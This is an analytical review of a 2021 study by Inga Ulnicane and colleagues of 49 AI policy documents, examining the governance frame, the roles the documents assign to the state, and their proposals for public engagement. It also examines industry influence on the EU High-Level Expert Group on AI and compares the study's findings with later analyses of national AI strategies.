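# "Framing governance for a contested emerging technology": the 2021 study of AI policy documents by Inga Ulnicane and colleagues

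## The question, the concepts and the 49 documents

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021) examines how policy documents on artificial intelligence (AI) treat governance, meaning who should steer the technology and by what means. Inga Ulnicane, William Knight, Tonii Leach, Bernd Carsten Stahl and Winter-Gladys Wanjiku wrote it at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. Leach took part as an intern and Wanjiku as a student on placement. The journal *Policy and Society* published the article online on 17 December 2020 and in print in June 2021, in a special issue on the governance of AI and robotics. The European Union (EU) funded the research through the Human Brain Project, a large programme in neuroscience and computing.

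Policy scholars had done little work on the governance of AI, which Taeihagh (2021), the editor of the special issue, called a "significantly underdeveloped area" in *Governance of artificial intelligence*. In a loud public debate, meanwhile, supporters of AI expected large gains for the economy and for services such as health care. Critics pointed to concentrated power, inequality, discrimination, and scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of social media data to influence elections. From 2016 onwards, governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups published many AI reports and strategies. Ulnicane and colleagues examine 49 of these documents, dating from 2016 to 2018, and ask how their writers used governance as a way to overcome the controversy.

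### Policy frames

The analysis uses the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön's concept of a policy frame, a story about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed". Anyone who accepts a frame's diagnosis is already partway to accepting its prescription. *Between representation and narration*, Braun's handbook chapter on frame analysis, gives the example of a dispute in which one side talks of "urban renewal" and the other of "gentrification". The two sides are describing the same events, but they disagree about what the problem is, who caused it and what should happen next. More facts will not settle the dispute, because each side's frame also determines which facts count. Rein and Schön developed the concept for stubborn disputes of this kind, and AI seemed to be the subject of one in the late 2010s.

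Rein and Schön also distinguished frames by the evidence an analyst uses to reconstruct them. Analysts reconstruct rhetorical frames from texts meant to persuade or justify, and action frames from observing what policy practitioners do. Suppose a ministry publishes a strategy that promises a national debate on AI but then consults only software firms. The analyst would reconstruct the rhetorical frame from the strategy and the action frame from the ministry's conduct. Ulnicane and colleagues reconstruct only a rhetorical frame and leave the comparison with an action frame to later research.

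Some specialists would regard that as a thin use of the concept. Braun reads Schön and Rein as locating framing in interaction, where people tell stories, hear rival ones and revise their own, and the analyst follows the stories as they change. In *From policy frames to framing*, Merlijn van Hulst and Dvora Yanow similarly treat framing as a political process, and they prefer the verb "framing" to the noun "frame". Finished documents preserve little of this process. A published parliamentary report, for example, shows little of the compromises behind it or the drafts its committee rejected.

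A second idea comes from Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide. Bacchi (2016), in *Problematizations in Health Policy*, argues that problems come into existence as particular sorts of problems within policies and policy proposals. An analyst should therefore look for what a given way of putting the problem leaves out. Ulnicane and colleagues apply this to the existence of AI strategies. Governments could have written about AI as one tool among several in their plans for health, climate change or the United Nations' development goals. Instead, they wrote documents about AI, starting with the technology and then looking for uses. The article's conclusion adds that the documents also neglect reform of the economic system, which may be the root of some of the worries about AI.

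Bacchi's approach and Rein and Schön's are not fully compatible. In a post on her website, *"Problem representations" Part II*, Bacchi rejects the idea that a "real" problem exists first and policy then represents it. Ulnicane and colleagues borrow her search for silences without adopting that larger claim. In a companion chapter, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the same five authors themselves say that large private companies and their profit motives have driven recent AI development. They treat the dominance of a few firms as a fact about the world as well as a theme in the texts.

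The article distinguishes the governance frame from the better-known ethics frame. In the ethics frame, the remedy for AI's risks is a set of principles, typically transparency, privacy, justice and fairness, which companies and public bodies adopt as guidelines. Scholars had studied this frame closely. The companion chapter cites one review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines and another of 112 documents. Critics had objected that the principles were vague, hard to put into practice, and convenient for interests that wanted to delay binding rules. The governance frame starts with the question of who has control. If an automated hiring system turned away qualified women, the remedy in the ethics frame would be a fairness principle for its developers, while in the governance frame it could be a regulator with the power to act and a say for job applicants in the system's design. Many documents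 contain both frames, so the distinction applies more clearly to individual arguments than to whole documents.

### Emerging technology and hype

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so "emerging technology" may seem an odd label for it sixty years later. Ulnicane and colleagues take the label from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, who derived a definition from 12 earlier studies. Their definition has five attributes:

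- radical novelty
- relatively fast growth
- coherence that lasts over time
- prominent impact
- uncertainty and ambiguity about how that impact will turn out

Rotolo and colleagues treat novelty as relative to the field in which people use the technology. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was radically new again when it connected lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and again when it carried voices. By the same reasoning, AI could be new to hospitals and welfare offices in 2016, after more data and computing power had made it useful there, even if the underlying ideas were old.

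The article lists four of the five attributes, omitting coherence, although the companion chapter gives all five. Coherence is the hardest to apply to AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body whose opinion is among the 49 documents, described AI as a "catch-all term" for many subfields, and Rotolo and colleagues warn that such general labels can group technologies that should be treated separately. Yet AI researchers also had long-standing conferences and journals, which in the same scheme are signs that a technology is no longer emerging. These problems don't undermine the article's argument, which depends mainly on uncertainty. When a technology's direction is unknown, there is a case for what innovation scholars call tentative governance, which uses provisional measures that leave room to experiment and learn.

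Emerging technologies also attract hype, and the article draws on work by Harro van Lente and colleagues on the "performative" function of expectations, meaning what expectations bring about. Suppose someone predicts that AI will transform the economy. Officials who hear the prediction put AI on the agenda and use the prediction to justify spending money and inviting other people to join in. As more of those people come to share the expectation, they gradually turn it into requirements and guidelines. This can happen whether or not the forecast is accurate. In this literature, "hype" means high shared expectations and implies no judgment about whether AI will meet them.

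The sequence is plausible, but the article offers little direct evidence that hype started it. Ulnicane and colleagues note that many bodies launched AI documents at almost the same time, and that some of the writers acknowledged reviewing other countries' policies. Imitation would explain much of this, as would the efforts of the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which brought AI to political leaders' attention. Hype probably worked through those same channels, so its effect cannot be separated from theirs using only a collection of finished documents.

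### Four modes of governance

"Governance" needs a definition because it is a looser term than "government". The article uses one from innovation policy scholars Susana Borrás and Jakob Edler, who define governance as the mechanisms by which state and societal actors interact and coordinate to regulate matters of social concern. The definition reflects a view, common in political science since the 1980s, that governments cannot steer complex systems alone.

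Borrás and Edler sort governance along two dimensions. One is whether state or non-state actors drive change. The other is whether coordination is hierarchical, dominated by a limited group, or has no obvious centre. Combining the two gives four modes. *The Roles of the State in the Governance of Socio-Technical Systems' Transformation* (Borrás and Edler, 2020) gives a case for each.

| | State actors drive change | Non-state actors drive change |
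|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical coordination** | Command and control (nuclear power) | Oligopoly (automated vehicles) |
| **Non-hierarchical coordination** | State as *primus inter pares*, or first among equals (smart cities) | Self-regulation (cryptocurrencies) |

The top right cell, oligopoly, matters most for what follows. Here the term means a way of steering a technology in which a few powerful non-state actors set the direction and others have to fit in, rather than its usual meaning, a market with few sellers. Ulnicane and colleagues use it for the position of the large technology companies in AI. Borrás and Edler's own example, the automated vehicle, is an application of AI.

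The table's right-hand column puts every actor outside the state in one category, including both multinational companies and patients' associations. A shift of influence from the state to "society" could therefore strengthen either. Ulnicane and colleagues name the distribution of power among different types of non-state actors as a key question, but they cannot answer it using the four modes. Borrás and Edler present the modes as ideal models and their 2020 work as a "pre-study". They picked four cases to illustrate the modes and drew from them 13 roles that a state can play.

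### How the team chose and read the documents

There is no database of policy documents comparable to those for scientific articles, so the team set its own four criteria for selecting them. A document had to focus strongly on AI, with the term in its title, summary or preface. It had to cover AI policy as a whole rather than a single sector or issue, such as jobs, education, financial services or health. It had to be self-contained, which excluded submissions to consultations. Finally, it had to address policy and governance at national, regional or global level, which the team used to exclude ethics guidelines.

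The researchers looked for candidate documents by following AI policy debates and events, identifying the main actors, and tracing references from one document to the next. They also went through four online collections, including the European Commission's AI Watch, but found that these covered governments and international organisations better than think tanks, consultancies and civil society. They acknowledge that they may have missed documents.

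To keep the work feasible, the team used only texts in English, whether originals or official translations, from the EU (which then included the United Kingdom), the United States, and international and regional organisations from those regions. The collection stops at the end of 2018, to leave time for writing the article. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) date the first national AI strategy to 2017, in Canada, and note that China and Finland followed within the year. Of those three countries, only Finland appears among the 49 documents. Faveri and Bhasin found national AI strategies in 95 countries by the end of 2025, so the article covers early and mostly Western examples of a kind of document that later spread worldwide.

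Six people then used the software package NVivo to code the documents, which means they marked and labelled relevant passages. They met regularly to discuss the research framework, compare results and clear up questions. In the last, qualitative step, the researchers read the coded passages for patterns and chose quotations to illustrate them.

Ulnicane and colleagues looked for passages under headings taken from scholarship, chiefly the role of the state and the role of society. They report that the documents use the word "governance" vaguely and inconsistently, sometimes in connection with government, sometimes with ethics or regulation, and hardly ever define it. The documents therefore could not supply such headings, and a search for the word would have produced many unrelated uses.

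That was a sensible solution, though it affects how one should read the results. The "governance frame" is the researchers' reconstruction, and few of the documents' writers would have used the phrase. A team that looks for passages on the state and on society will find them, so the presence of these two themes is closer to a premise than a finding. Braun objects generally to frame analysis that starts from ready-made categories, asking "why bother?" if analysts have already established the frames. The objection has less force here because the headings were broad. They did not fix in advance which roles the state would receive, or whether large companies would appear as a problem or as partners, so those results are findings.

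### Checking the annex

The article ends with a numbered list of all 49 documents. Eleven come from British government, regulatory or parliamentary sources. Five of these are from an informal group of parliamentarians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, and four of the five record single meetings. Another 10 documents come from EU bodies. Three come from the US federal government, all from 2016, the last full year of the Obama administration, so the next administration's approach to AI is missing. Besides Britain's, the only EU national governments on the list are those of France, Germany, Finland and Sweden, with none from southern or eastern Europe.

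Six organisations appear more than once and together produced 21 of the 49 documents: the parliamentary group, the European Commission, the European Parliament, the US Executive Office of the President, the AI Now Institute (a research institute at New York University) and the engineers' association IEEE. In total, the documents come from about 34 separate publishers. Agreement among the documents would therefore be weaker evidence of a broad consensus than agreement among 49 separate publishers, since an organisation tends to agree with its own earlier reports.

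Judging by their titles, some documents also seem not to fit the criteria. *Top 10 Principles for ethical artificial intelligence*, by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, looks like the kind of ethics guidelines that the fourth criterion was meant to exclude. The same doubt applies to IEEE's *Ethically aligned design*, a statement by the EU's advisory group on ethics and a report on ethical issues by the French data protection authority. The second criterion rules out documents on a single issue, such as jobs, but one of the parliamentary group's reports is about inequality, education, skills and jobs, and a paper by the British think tank IPPR is about employment. A guide from the British data protection regulator and a consultancy's manual on corporate risk are doubtful too.

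A title is weak evidence of content, and a text on ethics can contain a good deal about public decision-making. The EU ethics group, for example, wanted key decisions on AI regulation to come out of democratic debate. But the doubtful documents do matter to the analysis, which quotes IEEE, the ethics group and IPPR on public engagement. Without them, that part of the argument would lose some of its clearest passages, though the French and British parliamentary reports, the AI Now Institute and several international bodies would still support it.

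The article gives no count of how many documents contain a given theme and no figure for how often the six coders agreed. It uses phrases such as "often" and "a number of policy documents", which could mean eight documents or forty. Faveri and Bhasin, by contrast, recorded whether each theme was present or absent in 74 national strategies, so they could report that 71 supported national AI research and 23 had human rights among their goals. It is reasonable to ask how common a theme was in the 2021 study too, because coding a fixed set of texts under agreed headings is fairly close to measurement. Interpretive researchers may still answer that tallies are irrelevant, and Braun warns against judging an interpretive narrative by the standards of measurement.

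The study can show that certain ideas were circulating and the range of roles the documents' writers gave to the state and the public. Each quotation comes from a named document that anyone can look up. The study cannot show how widespread an idea was, whether it was gaining ground between 2016 and 2018, or whether governments differed from consultancies. Ulnicane and colleagues acknowledge that comparing countries and types of organisation would need a smaller set of documents and closer reading.

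Ulnicane and colleagues claim that the documents pay little attention to known difficulties of public engagement. This is the hardest claim in the article to support with their method, because one quotation can show that an idea is present, but showing that it is nearly absent requires searching all 49 documents for it under every name it might go by. The article does not report whether the coders did this.

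## Company dominance and the roles given to the state

Ulnicane and colleagues found that inequality and the concentration of power were two of the main worries in the documents. The British think tank IPPR described a "paradox of plenty", in which automation makes a society richer overall while many people and communities lose out. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute worried about the less visible power of those who design automated systems. Designers can use these systems to nudge people's behaviour and may also come to define what counts as ethical, while the weakest lose the means to contest how they are treated.

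The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) was more specific about who held the power. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an own-initiative opinion adopted that May, it wrote that "the vast majority" of AI development was in the hands of the "big five" technology companies, along with the platforms, data and expertise behind it. An EESC press release named the five as Amazon, Facebook, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Some of them offered their development platforms as open-source software, but the committee thought this did not guarantee full access. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the committee's president, Röpke (2025), in *AI and Democracy*, again raised the prospect of AI concentrating power "in the hands of a few".

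Ulnicane and colleagues call this situation an oligopoly, meaning that a few companies steer the technology. That goes a little further than the EESC did, since a company can own most of the data and expertise without deciding where a technology goes. The EESC passage is also the only one in the article that explicitly states that a few companies dominate AI development. Radu's (2021) study of 12 national strategies, *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, appeared in the same special issue and offers outside support. Radu notes that a handful of American and Chinese companies invest the most in AI research and have the largest presence in the industry bodies that develop standards. The term seems fair, since setting standards is a way of steering a technology.

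The same documents treat industry as a partner. The EESC said that businesses could not deal with AI's challenges alone, but it listed them among those who should be involved, along with governments, scientists, employers' associations and trade unions. Companies also helped write some of the texts. According to Radu, Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook contributed to Britain's AI Sector Deal, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former head of Nokia, worked with the team that drafted Finland's approach. Both countries' documents are among the 49. In South Korea, which the 2021 article does not cover, the committee in charge had 25 members from the private sector and five government officials.

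A European government could object to the dominant companies and still subsidise the firms that would like to compete with them, since "industry" includes both. Such governments objected to oligopoly partly because the dominant companies were foreign. The EESC suggested that a European AI infrastructure, perhaps with its own certificate, would encourage responsible development and also give the EU a competitive advantage. The French strategy that Radu quotes called for public authorities to set up platforms in several sectors, partly to stop one dominant private company from taking all the value.

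### Five roles for the state

If companies have too much control, the obvious remedy is a more active state, which Ulnicane and colleagues describe using Borrás and Edler's list of 13 roles a state can play. Some involve little intervention, such as the observer, which follows developments, and the warner, which alerts people to risks. Others involve a lot, such as the initiator, which uses its own knowledge and resources to change a system. The remaining roles are mitigator, opportunist, lead-user, gatekeeper, watchdog and the five that the 2021 article stresses.

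A **promoter** champions change. The article's first example is a report that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote for the French government. Villani wanted the state to be "a key driver" of the transformation and to set an example by using AI in its own work. Setting an example in this way sounds more like the role of a lead-user, which helps to create a market by being an early customer, and the article does not explain how the coders told such similar roles apart. However, Radu quotes the French strategy as calling state involvement in AI for banking and insurance "undesirable".

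A **guarantor** directly secures a system against financial, security or safety risks. To illustrate this role, the article quotes a call for the government to "set the boundaries for what AI can and cannot do". It wrongly attributes the quotation to a report from the British Parliament. The text comes from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published it with a think tank, the Big Innovation Centre. Members of both Houses run such groups, which have no official status in Parliament. The collection contains reports from a House of Commons committee and from the House of Lords, but the article quotes neither on this role.

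The slip affects the argument because a reader could easily conclude that governments were promising protection, when in both guarantor passages other people were asking them for it. The other guarantor passage comes from an academic panel, the One Hundred Year Study on AI, while all three promoter passages come from texts written by or for governments, in France, the United States and Sweden. Britain did not go on to regulate heavily. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a Dutch comparison of national approaches, describes the country as a very large investor with light regulation and a state-backed AI Security Institute.

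A **facilitator** makes it easier for others to carry out changes that they have begun. A policy brief from the Wilson Center, an American think tank, proposed public funding to bring companies, universities and government agencies together in research before the companies compete. Ulnicane and colleagues add that the American state had moved from promoter to facilitator. They cite an AI Now report that describes how military agencies funded early computing research and how state agencies now collaborate with private corporations. Under Borrás and Edler's definitions, the state was arguably an initiator in the earlier period, since those agencies spent their own money on the work.

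A **moderator** arbitrates or negotiates between opposed social and political positions. The study's example is a report by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, on the importance of cooperating with stakeholders. Cooperation is much weaker than arbitration, and this role is the least well supported of the five.

As an **enabler of societal engagement**, the state encourages stakeholders to help decide the direction of change. For example, the European Commission planned a European AI Alliance, a platform open to many kinds of stakeholder.

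In Borrás and Edler's case of oligopoly, automated vehicles, the state was a promoter and a facilitator. A government could therefore play both roles in AI and leave the large companies in charge. The guarantor and the moderator appear in their case of nuclear power, and the enabler in their case of smart cities. With only one case for each mode, the pattern is suggestive at best, but it implies that the answer to company dominance depends mainly on the guarantor, moderator and enabler. Ulnicane and colleagues have little evidence for two of those three roles. They also put little emphasis on the watchdog, which checks that everyone follows agreed rules, although someone worried about five very large companies might want that role first.

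Ulnicane and colleagues interpret the mix of roles as an attempt to appeal to both sides of the controversy. Promoting and facilitating AI should please people who hope for its benefits, and guaranteeing safety should reassure people who fear its risks. Moderating and enabling give the two groups a way to talk. This is plausible, but a mix of roles is weak evidence of such an aim. Borrás and Edler found six roles in smart cities, where open conflict was rare, and stress that states take on several roles at once. A government that funds research and also enforces data protection law may just be doing its ordinary work. Drafts of the documents, or interviews with their writers, would be better evidence of the writers' intentions.

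The quoted passages also do not specify which role should take priority when roles conflict. For example, a health ministry might pay for a system that reads scans and then learn that the system misses tumours in some patients. As a promoter, the ministry would have a reason to continue, but as a guarantor it would have a reason to stop.

### A test against 1,829 measures

The 2021 article pools its documents, so it cannot show that promoter and guarantor roles usually occur together in a single text. For that one needs scores for individual strategies. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, provide them for 22 countries and the EU. They found 1,829 policy measures in the 23 strategies, including grants, laws, advisory councils and public courses, and compared each strategy's measures with four ideal types of state:

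- The entrepreneurial state intervenes strongly to stimulate AI, mainly through public investment and networks.
- The regulatory state intervenes strongly to control risks, through laws and oversight bodies.
- The market-oriented state intervenes little and leaves companies room to innovate.
- The self-regulation-promoting state also intervenes little, and relies on industry's own codes and standards to control risks.

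Ulnicane and colleagues base the "light-touch approach" of the market-oriented state on a 2017 paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. That paper is also one of the 49 documents in their study. They list it in their annex but never quote it, so their account of a shared call for a more active state omits at least one clear exception.

Djeffal and colleagues scored each strategy between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to each type, counting any score above 0.5 as a resemblance. Ten strategies resemble both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory type: those of China, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea. South Korea barely qualifies, scoring 0.54 on the regulatory type. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that the main divide is between active and passive states, and that most governments are willing both to promote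 AI and to regulate it. The types do not match Borrás and Edler's roles exactly, but these results are good support for pairing the roles of promoter and guarantor.

However, the article's promoter quotations come from three countries, none of which resembles the entrepreneurial type. Germany and Finland do, and their strategies are also among the 49 documents.

| Strategy | Entrepreneurial | Regulatory | Market-oriented | Self-regulation-promoting |
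|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Finland | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

One explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Ulnicane and colleagues looked at how the documents describe the state, and Djeffal and colleagues looked at the instruments that the strategies propose. A government can call itself the driver of a transformation but propose very few measures to bring it about. It would still be a promoter in Borrás and Edler's sense, because a promoter can work through speeches and visions of the future. On this view, France and Sweden described an active state but proposed few instruments.

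That would be striking if both teams had read the same texts, but they probably did not. Djeffal and colleagues excluded strategies that no government body had passed, and their article does not list the documents they coded. Villani wrote his report for the government, which is different from the government adopting a strategy. Vinnova's report came from an agency, and the Swedish government published a separate strategy in 2018. Djeffal and colleagues also found only 21 measures for France, which would be very few if they had coded Villani's report, since it is long and full of proposals.

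The scores also seem to depend on how many measures a strategy contains. Djeffal and colleagues mention six strategies with more than 100 measures, all of which resemble the entrepreneurial type. The three with the fewest measures, those of Austria (10), France and Sweden (21 each), all score 0.10 or less on that type. Austria scores 0.03 even though public investment features prominently in its strategy. France mostly proposes direct regulation and sets up many formal institutions, two marks of the regulatory type, yet it scores only 0.33 on that type. Short strategies apparently tend to score low on every active type of state, so France's score of 0.04 is poor evidence of a passive government. The ten combined strategies are also somewhat weaker support than they look, because five of them have more than 100 measures.

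Both studies also examine only what governments wrote. Djeffal and colleagues say that the American strategy may show how the United States sees itself, and that the country could act quite differently. A list of proposed measures is more concrete than a statement of principle, but it is still part of the rhetorical frame.

Another classification, which covers 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021, builds on the roles in the 2021 article. It sorts the strategies' contents into 13 functions of government (unrelated to Borrás and Edler's 13 roles) and groups these into three broader roles: development, control and promotion. All three appear in every strategy, which again fits the view that states combine several roles. But the results for individual countries differ from those of Djeffal and colleagues, who found Sweden the closest of all to the self-regulation-promoting type. Here, a statistical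 model of word use assigned more than 70 per cent of Sweden's strategy to control, probably because "control" includes ethics and data policy as well as regulation. The finding that states combine roles is more reliable than the labels for whole countries, which evidently depend heavily on how researchers define the categories.

### Soft and hard governance

Ulnicane and colleagues quote calls for both hard governance, which works through binding law, and soft governance, which works through guidelines, voluntary codes and technical standards that courts do not normally enforce. The all-party group wanted "appropriate regulation", and the European policy arm of the engineers' association IEEE wanted public authorities to develop technical standards with bodies such as IEEE itself. Ulnicane and colleagues do not say which kind was more common.

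Radu's study suggests that soft governance prevailed. It covers strategies released between 2017 and 2019 by 12 countries, six of which also appear in the 2021 collection. All the strategies except the Chinese and American ones emphasise ethical principles, and Radu found very few limits on AI development in any of the 12 countries' strategies. Most governments planned new councils or committees to oversee AI. Industry generally held at least a third of the seats on these bodies, and campaign groups were less well represented. The strategies gave the state broad roles, such as world leader or overseer of adoption, but were vague about the measures it would need to perform them. Radu considers this vagueness deliberate, a way for governments to keep their options open. That may be right, but we cannot tell from the finished strategies whether their writers were being careful or had simply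 not decided.

The count by Djeffal and colleagues looks more balanced, with 158 hard measures, such as laws and directives, and 146 soft ones, such as guidelines and frameworks. In the 31-strategy classification, ethics and regulation each appeared in 24 documents. But Djeffal and colleagues counted another 63 certificates, standards and labels separately, and adding these to the soft measures gives 209. The hard measures also include immigration laws meant to attract skilled workers, which do not restrict AI. Binding limits on what companies may do with AI were therefore probably a good deal rarer than soft measures.

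Public investment was far more common than either, with 816 measures. Promotional measures far outnumbered protective ones. But these counts give a major statute and a minor guideline equal weight, even though a single law can change more than dozens of grants.

The general pattern has persisted. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, analysed the strategies of 25 countries up to June 2025 and found that state support for innovation still dominates, together with a mixture of public and private governance. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by the European think tank CERRE, found that every jurisdiction it examined aims both to prevent harm and to promote innovation. It also found that priorities and trade-offs between these aims vary, which makes them more informative about a particular government than the presence of both aims.

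### The five roles in French policy today

The roles can also be applied to newer material, such as France's current strategy. The example below is an illustration and not a finding of any of the studies above.

The French state acted as a promoter, in Borrás and Edler's sense, when its president announced investments of €109 billion in AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to TechSverige's *It's not just the AI entrepreneurs who have a job to do* (2025), a commentary from the Swedish technology industry's trade body, the money was mostly for data centres and came from private and international investors. The announcement therefore does not fit Djeffal and colleagues' idea of an entrepreneurial state, which invests and takes risks itself. France does this too, through its large public investment plan France 2030, and it is also a facilitator where the plan supports other organisations'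 projects.

The state's roles as moderator and enabler are harder to find. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* mentions that independent experts, including a committee on generative AI, have helped assess and improve French policy. But advising a government is different from arbitrating between opposed groups, and consulting experts does not involve the wider public in the decision.

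The OECD notes that France was the first EU member state to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network aims to improve understanding, so joining it fits the role of observer or warner more than that of guarantor. Most of the binding rules on AI in France now come from the EU's AI Act, so anyone who looks for the guarantor role only in French strategy documents would miss much of the protection that people in France have.

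## Public engagement and the difficulties the documents leave out

Public engagement is the documents' second remedy for the dominance of a few companies. It means involving people outside government, industry and research in decisions about a technology. The AI Now Institute complained in its 2016 report that the people AI systems directly affect rarely have a role in designing them. Ulnicane and colleagues found many proposals to change this, including "multi-stakeholder" forums, partnerships and dialogues.

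### Which publics, and for what

The documents differed on who should be involved. IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' association, valued academics, companies and officials for their expertise. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, reported that AI experts themselves did not want to leave AI "to just the experts". The EESC's list extended to consumers, hospitals and philosophers. AI Now wanted developers to design systems with members of the communities that automated decisions affect.

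The documents also contain several reasons for engaging the public. Villani wanted a policy of inclusion that would stop AI from widening inequality and use AI to reduce it. The ITU wanted the needs of the most vulnerable people to guide design. Ulnicane and colleagues add that what society needs from AI is far from obvious, so people have to work it out in debate, for example about the future of jobs.

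Bias was another reason given for public engagement. AI Now's 2017 report argued that a more diverse group of developers would bring a wider range of views, and it asked companies and universities to publish figures on women and minorities in AI research. The article treats this as part of public engagement, but it is a proposal about recruitment, and a company could hire a representative staff without consulting anyone outside the company.

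The proposed formats were mostly vague. Villani recommended a diverse social forum where people could decide democratically which forms of AI were appropriate for French society. Other documents called for a global debate, and the EESC offered to promote a European one. None of the passages in the article explains who would choose the members of such a forum, or what would happen if the government disliked its conclusions. The World Economic Forum came closest to admitting a problem when it conceded that achieving a multi-stakeholder approach, rather than governance "merely dominated by leading transnational companies", "will not be easy".

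### Responsible Innovation and three difficulties

Ulnicane and colleagues judge these proposals against a long tradition of research on public engagement with science. Responsible Innovation is a recent branch of that tradition. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set it out in 2013 as a framework with four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) lists techniques for each dimension.

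Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first. Anticipation would mean assessing beforehand which patients might lose out. For reflexivity, the developers could work with a social scientist or ethicist who questions their assumptions. Inclusion could mean holding focus groups with patients. Responsiveness would mean changing or even halting the system based on the results. Inclusion alone would achieve little, because the hospital could listen to its patients and then install the system unchanged.

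Only one of the 49 documents, IEEE's *Ethically aligned design*, engages with this research in any detail. The approach has limits as a model for national policy because researchers have mostly applied it to single projects and laboratories.

The article's main criticism is that the documents give little consideration to three difficulties familiar to anyone who has organised public engagement: reaching consensus, paying for the exercise and preventing capture, in which an organised interest steers a public process towards its own ends. The article lists these difficulties without explaining how each could defeat the purpose of engagement.

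Consensus is hard to reach because people want incompatible things. If shopkeepers want cameras that recognise known thieves, and the people such cameras often misidentify don't want them, participants in a forum can report the disagreement or find wording vague enough for both sides. Either way, officials still have to decide, without having learned from the forum what "society" needs.

Public engagement places demands on participants as well as organisers. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and read every draft, but a carer on a low income probably can't attend at all. An exercise meant to reduce inequality may then mainly record the opinions of people with time and money.

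Capture happens partly because business interests are often better organised and resourced than the general public, as Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues note, citing the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A rule on AI might cost a few firms a lot of money but affect millions of other people only slightly, so each firm has a stronger reason to take part. This is the most serious of the three difficulties for the documents' argument, because public engagement is meant to reduce companies' dominance but could give them another place to exercise it. Inviting more groups would dilute the companies' influence, but would also make the process more expensive and agreement less likely.

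### The European Commission's expert group

The article gives one example, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission planned to appoint up to 30 members but appointed 52 in June 2018. They had to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Ulnicane and colleagues write that industry representatives "largely dominated" the group, with limited representation from civil society and academia.

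The membership figures only partly support this. Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher and member of the group, gave one count in slides he presented at the European Parliament. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives another. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton gave a third in his reply to a parliamentary question (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022).

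| Source | Total | Business | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Breton (final membership) | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

The totals differ because some members left and the Commission replaced them, and EUobserver probably counted everyone who ever served. In *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, which was exactly half of the original group. Business was therefore the largest bloc but never had a majority. "Limited representation" is a poor description of academics, who held more than a third of the seats. It fits civil society much better, since only six of Breton's ten came from civil society and the other four came from public authorities.

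Seats are an imperfect measure of influence, however. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Two academics with such ties, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, replied that the money had not affected their work.

The best evidence of industry influence concerns "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would rule out. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draft some. Their candidates included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then objected to the word "non-negotiable", saying "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." The final text uses "critical concerns" instead. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC,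 another member, also told Klöver and Fanta that an industry lobbyist had pushed to remove the term "red lines".

Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", which he defines as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives the fullest reply in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so anyone who wanted binding ones should complain to the Commission. The group worked by consensus, which she says prevented any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views. Members could write a dissenting opinion, but none did. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU consider mandatory checks, before use, on AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

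Her last point is the strongest. If companies were using the group to prevent regulation, they failed. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, and the resulting AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, which is close to one of Metzinger's red lines. There is little sign of a long delay either. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but its recommendations still appeared in June 2019.

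The argument from consensus is weaker. A consensus rule stops a group from imposing a text, but it also gives great power to anyone willing to walk out. Academics had this power as well as industry. Floridi and another academic, Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave over a section on long-term risks from very advanced AI, and the section became a footnote. Smuha recalls that members argued about this subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their opinions often did not depend on whether they came from industry, academia or civil society.

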